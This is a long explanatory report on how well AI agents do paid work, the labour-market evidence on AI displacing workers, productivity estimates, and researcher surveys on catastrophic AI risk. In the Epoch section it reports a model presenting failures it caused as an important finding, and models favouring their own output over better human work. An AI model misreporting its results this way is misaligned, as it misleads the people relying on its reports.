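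The cost of failed attempts also matters. At a success rate of 15.8%, it takes about 6.3 attempts on average to get one acceptable result. If each attempt cost $100 in computing, an acceptable result would cost about $630, roughly the average price of a freelancer's version, and someone would still have to check every attempt. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, so using it would save money only if most attempts cost well below that.

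### What passes and what fails

In the first round, the successful projects were mostly audio and image work, along with some writing and data retrieval. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and wrote code for interactive charts. Evaluators marked 46% of the agents' deliverables as poor in quality, 36% as incomplete, 18% as corrupt or unusable files and 15% as inconsistent, with some in more than one category. One typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In another, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

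By July the failures were less crude. One brief asked for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were carelessly made. Another asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables on its page and considers none of them acceptable as finished work.

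How long the work takes a person predicts whether an agent will succeed on METR's software tasks, but not on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where success rates were flat or rose slightly with human working time. Current agents cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore cannot be used to estimate how many freelance projects an agent could complete.

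The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it first adjusted to match people's overall acceptance rate on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects that the judge accepted. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center says the judge made these errors because judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software, which agents still operate poorly.

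### Two other tests of office work

GDPval, from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, also test kinds of work that people are paid to do, but their designs differ. Brand and Burnham compared all three in February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Content | mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | investment banking, management consulting, corporate law |
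| Origin of tasks | real past projects | experts devised them | experts devised them and made them hard for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | up to 2 hours |
| Material supplied | only what the task needs | only what the task needs | many irrelevant files as well |
| Who judges | people, against a professional's work | people, against a professional's work | an AI model, against a checklist |
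| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% combines the 60% of cases in which experts preferred its work to the professional's with the 14% they called a tie. An expert's preference does not establish that an employer could use the document unchecked, because a clear, well-laid-out quote may still contain a wrong price.

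*APEX-Agents* (2026) puts more weight on finding the right information. Professionals spent 5 to 10 days working on mock projects and produced the files for 33 "worlds". An agent receives a question, such as whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and has to find the relevant documents among those of unrelated clients. The best model scored 24% when the test appeared in January 2026.

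Brand and Burnham conclude that the tasks in all three tests are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a profession. Each task starts with complete written instructions and ends with a single delivery. Employees often have to find out what a client or manager wants, revise the work after feedback and follow company policies that the request doesn't mention. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would mainly change how people work. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

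This weakens the evidence from high scores more than the evidence from low ones. An agent that fails 84% of freelance projects, even with a complete brief, is clearly not ready to take over those freelancers' jobs. But an agent that completed every project might still be unable to get a brief out of a client who hasn't decided what they want.

ORGWorld, a newer test, covers some of what the three leave out. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes simulated nine-hour workdays in which an agent's responsibilities change and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If each day's result were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time.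 That is too unreliable for unsupervised work, but the top two models' large lead over most others suggests that this ability is improving quickly.

### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, where the models have to gather the context themselves. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Someone would have had to revise or reject every piece.

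A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It had carried out most of the steps, but its conclusion was wrong, and a reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

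Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Every model fell short of the employee standard, but Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if they are supposed to check their own work.

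Models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, models will always fail everything that is left. The average score and the list of dropped tasks are better measures of progress. Between the two rounds, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, while OpenAI's did not change. Epoch is also one small employer with unusual work, so the percentages don't apply directly to other offices.

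### Consistency, and how errors add up

An employer needs to know how often an AI system succeeds and whether it will keep succeeding on the same kind of work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 right if asked all four variants in a group four times each.

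The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of groups. Small differences between models grew under this stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on groups of 16. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, made up 73% of wrong answers. More computation before answering helped greatly with arithmetic and symbols but hardly helped with vision.

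These scores make the models look worse than they usually are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times out of 16. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on vision, while the models did the reverse, so a manager who has learned to anticipate people's mistakes will not automatically anticipate an AI's.

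Errors matter more when each step of a job depends on the one before. Suppose that a project has 50 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a mistake in any step spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a good result is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Now add a check after each step that catches a share $c$ of the mistakes, and assume that the agent always corrects a mistake once it knows about it. With $p$ as the success rate per step and $n$ as the number of steps, the chance becomes

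$$P = \big(1-(1-p)(1-c)\big)^n$$

| Share of mistakes caught | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| none | 36% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A check that catches 90% of mistakes cuts the agent's failure rate from 64% to 10% without making the agent more skilled. This is why a fairly small improvement in checking can turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and why people, who also make mistakes, can finish long projects.

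Results from Humanity's First Exam suggest that mistakes are less random than the calculation assumes. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were random, it would get a question right on all 16 tries about 70% of the time, but the measured figure was 92.4%. The model tends to get the same few questions wrong every time and the rest right every time, so on steps it has mastered, it is more reliable than the calculation implies.

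The same pattern makes asking a model again a poor way to check its work. With four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one right answer on 97.9% of them, hardly more than with one try. Even a perfect method for choosing among its answers would have fixed almost none of its mistakes. A good check has to add something the first attempt lacked, such as the result of running the code or the view of someone with different weaknesses. Such checks are common in software but scarce for a logo or a research plan.

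### Programmers with AI assistants

Even when AI can't do a whole job, it may let one person do the work of several. Early in 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer was allowed to use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were much weaker then, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

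METR's *Progress Report* (February 2026) updated the result, saying that newer models do speed programmers up materially, probably by more than the new data suggested. Some programmers had refused to take part, or had withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to work without it.

If a programmer has ten one-hour jobs and AI halves the time for five of them, the total falls from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. But if the programmer withholds four of those five from the trial, the total for the remaining six falls only from 6 hours to 5.5, a saving of about 8%.

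Many programmers also now run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for two hours may finish three jobs, but each would be recorded as taking two hours. For both reasons, METR considers this kind of trial unreliable and has been looking for other methods, such as analysing records of what coding agents do. The February result supports the claim that AI speeds up programming, but not any particular figure for how much.

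Work that AI produces faster is not always usable. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. Maintainers also care whether other people can read and extend the code, which the test does not measure.

### The parts that remain with people

The work AI is taking over fastest is producing documents, code, images and charts, especially when someone has already clearly described what they should contain. AI is clearly weak at understanding images, but it is improving quickly. On the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right for 31% of the groups, Fable 5.2 for 62% and GPT-6.2 Astra for 90%. Better vision should help with design, architecture and other work where an agent has to look at what it has made to correct it.

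People still do most of the checking in fields where a program can't. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent improved results on freelance projects, but an AI judge that accepts nearly three times as much work as people do can't yet replace the person who decides whether the work is good enough to send. People also still decide which questions are worth asking and which findings matter. Fable 5.2's higher average at Epoch may mean this gap is narrowing too, but we can't tell from an average whether the gains came from judgment or from easier requirements.

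There is much less evidence on whether AI can do work that consists of dealing with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes all physical work and anything that requires talking to a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

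Responsibility is different from all of these because a better model does not automatically take it over. If a building plan is wrong, the client wants someone to hold accountable. Whether an AI company could fill that role is up to clients, insurers and courts.

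## Has AI actually displaced human workers?

AI has taken over many individual tasks from people, and it has probably made first jobs harder to find in some occupations. None of the main studies has found that it caused large job losses across a whole economy. In the United States, which has some of the most detailed evidence, unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

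### How automating a task can create jobs

Many economists who study automation use a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who explained it for a wider audience in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks and assume that firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation changes the demand for labour in three ways. Machines replace people in some tasks. Costs fall and customers buy more, so firms need more people for the remaining tasks. Over time, new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

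Suppose 250 translators work 40 hours a week at $50 an hour. A document takes 10 hours, half for drafting and half for checking and talking to the client, so they finish 1,000 documents a week at $500 each. AI then takes over all the drafting for $50 a document. Each document now needs only five hours of human work, and its cost falls to $300.

If customers still wanted 1,000 documents, half the translators would lose their jobs. How many more documents they buy at the lower price depends on the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If prices fall in line with costs and wages stay the same, the number of translators becomes

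$$250 \times 0.5 \times 0.6^{-\varepsilon}$$

| Elasticity of demand | Documents per week | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 161 |
| 1 | 1,667 | 208 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 347 |

Employment rises if the elasticity is above about 1.36. With an elasticity of 1, the profession loses 42 of its 250 jobs, but a new task could replace them. If 50 translators found work correcting texts that clients had translated with chatbots, the profession would have 258 jobs.

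The same arithmetic gives a reason not to rely on past employment figures. Let $a$ be the share of the original work that AI does, still at a fifth of the human cost. The number of translators is then

$$250 \times \frac{1-a}{(1-0.8a)^{\varepsilon}}$$

With an elasticity of 2, employment rises to 391 when AI does three-quarters of the work. It is still 319 at 90%, returns to 250 at about 94% and reaches zero at 100%. The profession could grow for years while AI took over most of its work, then disappear quickly. New tasks would prevent that loss only if people did them better or more cheaply than AI. People are less certain to have that advantage over a general system than over a power loom.

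EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports two views of how AI affects demand for economists. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, and estimates that ten people with AI could now do much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, who also worked there, says that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped to increase demand for economists. Both can be right, because Furman estimated the staff needed for a fixed amount of work, while Mulligan described a case where demand grew.

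### Fewer first jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then divided them into five groups.

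Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

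The 19% is the gap between young workers' employment trends in more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people who lost work. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in 2022, about 57 worked in exposed occupations and 43 in less exposed ones. Those numbers then changed to about 51 and 47, so the total fell from 100 to 98. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering the first number and raising the second. Young people still did worse than older workers, whose employment grew in every age group.

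The gap came from slower hiring, not dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the others. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a similar result from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors.

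The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do whole tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing written knowledge than knowledge gained through years of practice, and that most of what new graduates know is the written kind.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In one version of the analysis, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. That result is compatible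 with both no effect and the full original gap.

Adjusting for education is debatable. If demand for graduates fell for some unrelated reason, the adjustment keeps that fall from being mistaken for an effect of AI, but if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

Timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline in hiring to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the dates better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This argument works well for the last two years but less well for 2023, when AI systems were much weaker and few firms had reorganised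 their work around them.

### Why studies of the whole economy find so little

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the share of American workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share in occupations exposed to AI should fall, and more of the unemployed should come from them. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the Lab found neither change in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was shifting slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the shift had begun before ChatGPT. EconoTimes reports that in its most recent analysis, from October 14, 2026, the Lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

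This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers amounts to about 0.6% of all workers over three and a half years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread displacement. Employment rose 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. The Lab's researchers accept that their method could miss a small disruption, although they would expect it to detect a large one.

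The studies also measure different outcomes. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and instead works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can stay the same while good first jobs become scarcer.

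Household surveys include few young workers in any one group of occupations, which makes small effects hard to see. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used such data to measure the monthly rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds moved from not working into the most exposed jobs. The rate started at 2.65% and hardly changed relative to that of workers aged 30 to 49. However, the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the data cannot rule out a fall of more than a quarter.

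The ADP data are large and precise, but they overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations, and they leave out any firm that opened or closed during the period. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.

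Danish records avoid some of these difficulties because they cover the whole country and researchers can link them to surveys of who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and that workers reported benefits, but that adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years, even in early-career jobs. This is the best evidence that using chatbots at work did not by itself reduce employment. We can infer little from it about the agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks.

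The Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US published a larger estimate in November 2026. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the decline started only five months after ChatGPT's release, and it followed a pandemic hiring boom. The researchers accept that the end of that boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the shortfall.

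These findings fit a modest reduction in entry-level hiring better than mass displacement or no effect. How much of that reduction AI caused is still uncertain.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

US employers attributed 101,743 announced job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, more than to any other reason, according to the *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). This figure, which news reports often cite, is 23% of the 443,604 cuts counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps people who have lost their jobs find new ones.

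Employers had attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI by the end of November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. The monthly figure was about 17,000 in the first half of the year, fewer than 5,000 from July to October, and 20,992 in November. AI's capabilities did not change that erratically, so a few large announcements probably account for most of the variation.

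Total job cuts also fell, to 692,510 up to November, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Most of the fall in the first half of the year came from government, where huge cuts in 2025 were not repeated. Without government, the first-half total fell by only about 7%. US employers have laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical recent month, so the 101,743 cuts attributed to AI over six months are about 1% of the total.

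Some of these cuts don't involve AI taking over anyone's work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that technology companies are automating roles but also moving money towards AI. If a company dismisses 1,000 marketing staff to help pay for data centres, it has cut jobs because of AI, but AI hasn't taken over the marketing. The figures also include planned cuts, some of which take years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

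Employers have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, a practice critics call "AI washing". *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, on why a chief executive would rather tell investors that the world is changing than admit to mismanagement. Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, also suspects that some firms present layoffs caused by past over-hiring as good news.

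Companies also have reasons to under-report AI's role in layoffs, because blaming AI can anger the remaining staff and attract politicians' attention. When Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, it said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy, which outsiders cannot easily check. More importantly, layoff counts leave out people whom firms never hired. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, human resources executives say AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

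The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses the Challenger figures to estimate how much income each US state is losing to AI. The estimate covers the wages attached to announced job cuts. It leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and any jobs that AI creates, according to CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), so the net loss could be much smaller.

### Productivity and labour's share of income

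If AI were doing a large amount of work that people used to do, output per hour of human work should rise quickly. US output per hour has recently grown by roughly 2–3% a year, close to the average of a little over 2% since the late 1940s. Even a faster rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because output per hour also rises when firms buy better equipment or less productive businesses close.

The fall in labour's share of income looks more like a sign of displacement. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, less than at the turn of the century.

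However, the decline began long before today's AI, and AI can lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. Gross domestic income also includes profits, depreciation and taxes on imports. The data centre boom has brought chip makers large profits, and the chips lose value quickly, which adds to depreciation. Tariffs have increased the taxes on imports. If pay is 50 out of a total of 100 and these other items together grow by 1, labour's share falls to 49.5% with every worker still employed.

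A falling labour share with ordinary productivity growth could also have a more worrying cause, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies. These are just good enough to replace people but hardly reduce costs. If AI drafting in the translation example cost $240 a document instead of $50, the total cost would fall only from $500 to $490. Even with an elasticity of 2, employment would drop from 250 to about 130, because the small saving would add little demand. The national figures are not enough to separate this effect from those of profits, depreciation and tariffs.

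### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates how much AI would raise US total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Under a standard result for small changes, the gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could help with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested labour savings of 27%, and labour made up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the overall saving was 14.4%. The gain is then

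$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

The formula is still useful, but the inputs describe the AI of 2023 and earlier. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from people using AI as an assistant. The result changes a great deal with other values:

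| Assumption | Share of tasks | Labour saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's main estimate | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Automating every exposed task is profitable | 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
| AI affects half of all tasks | 50% | 27% | 7.2% |
| AI affects half of all tasks and does most of the work | 50% | 80% | 21% |

The last row amounts to about 2% a year on top of normal growth, around 30 times Acemoglu's figure. None of the rows is a forecast. The sharp rise in automation rates on freelance projects suggests that the original inputs are now too low, but those projects are a small and unusual part of the economy.

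The formula is also only a rough guide for changes as large as those in the last row, because tasks depend on one another. Suppose half of all costs are for tasks AI cannot do, and every product needs both kinds of task in fixed proportions. Even if AI did the other half for free, total costs would only halve, so output for the same resources could at most double. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out entirely new products and faster scientific progress. Acemoglu did not expect these to matter much within ten years, but that assumption looks weaker after the mathematical results of 2026.

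### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Nine years later, Brookings described radiologists as busier and better paid than ever, although AI could already outperform doctors. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Lohr reported in the New York Times in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

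Part of the explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading, each radiologist could handle about 56% more cases, so employment would fall unless demand grew by at least that much. Demand for scans has grown as populations age and scanning gets cheaper.

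But AI has not taken over reading scans either. Most of the hundreds of approved programs detect only one or a few conditions, many perform worse in a new hospital than in tests, and regulators and insurers generally expect a doctor to sign the report. Growing demand has therefore not yet had to make up for radiologists losing their main task. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his forecast had been too broad, that he had meant it only for image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

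Radiology is good evidence that a machine can match experts on a profession's best-known task for years without reducing their numbers. It is weaker evidence about general systems that could also write the report, discuss it with the surgeon and check the next patient's history, because radiologists have so far faced mostly narrow programs.

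## Do AI experts really expect civilisation to be destroyed?

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys do not expect AI to destroy civilisation, but many think it could. In the largest survey to ask for probabilities, a majority put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or more. Hinton, whose forecast about radiologists was wrong, now puts the chance at 10–20%. A few people consider catastrophe nearly certain, and some equally prominent researchers think the idea is far-fetched.

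### The survey behind most of the headlines

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of those invited took part. The researchers asked nearly everyone one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also asked almost the whole sample to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give probabilities adding up to 100% for five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

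| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Answers to the fourth question are the best evidence of whether these researchers expect a disaster. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Only one in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 25% or more, so at most about one in ten thought them more likely than not. Even among those who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

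The first three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers can't tell us how many respondents had human deaths in mind.

Respondents gave higher probabilities to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. The former cannot be more probable, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but random groups of this size would rarely differ so much by chance. Perhaps naming a cause makes extinction easier to picture.

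The jump in the median from 5% to 10% reflects a small change in the answers. On the first wording, at least half of respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more. Hardly anyone answered in between, because people who guess at a probability like this choose round numbers. A rise from 47% to 51% in the share answering 10% or more was therefore enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Newspapers that report different medians may be describing almost the same set of opinions.

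Opinion had barely moved since the previous year. Grace and colleagues had asked much smaller groups the first two questions in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and the medians were the same, at 5% and 10%. The means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose that five researchers give these answers to the first question:

1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 63%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, or 81/5 = 16.2%, which happens to match the survey. Four of the five researchers gave a number below the mean. If the most worried researcher answered 99% instead of 63%, the mean would rise to 23.4% but the median would stay at 5%. Without that person, the mean would be 4.5%.

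"AI researchers put the risk at 16%" is therefore a misleading description of the typical researcher. The mean can still be useful. If one of the five understood the risk better than the rest and nobody could tell which, it would be reasonable to weight their estimates equally, which gives 16.2%. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are, while the median does not.

People who combine forecasts often use a third method. They convert each probability to odds (10% becomes 10 to 90) and take the geometric mean:

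$$\left(\frac{1}{99}\cdot\frac{2}{98}\cdot\frac{5}{95}\cdot\frac{10}{90}\cdot\frac{63}{37}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.073$$

Odds of 0.073 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 6.8%. So the same five opinions can be summarised as 5%, 6.8% or 16.2%, and a report that gives only one figure leaves out most of what the five people think.

Whichever summary is best, a mean of 16.2% implies that at most about 32% of respondents expected the outcome, meaning they gave it a probability of 50% or higher. A larger share would have pushed the mean above 16.2% even if everyone else had answered 0%.

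### What researchers name when asked an open question

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London instead asked an open question. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, they emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analysed 4,260 complete responses. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and gave a blank box for the answer. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories.

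| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Only 3.4% of the answers were categorised as existential risk. That figure is a little low as a measure of concern about losing control, because related worries went into other categories. One was alignment and control, where "alignment" means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Another was disempowerment, where one answer described humans gradually losing their place as AI systems became more capable and general. Adding these two categories and advanced AI brings the total to at most 10.4%, which is still a small minority, or less if some answers fell into two of these categories.

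According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the same researchers thought that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two are about equal, and 9% thought the risks are greater.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Grace survey, because they measure something else. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious harm from disinformation at 95% could sensibly name disinformation as the main worry. In principle, all 4,260 researchers could have given extinction a 5% chance while almost none of them wrote it in the box. The London team accepts this limit in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, explaining that they valued the answers as a picture of what researchers currently see as risks, not as predictions.

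O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the Grace survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and they point out that the organisation behind it, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to answer the survey. He objected that its questions presuppose existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

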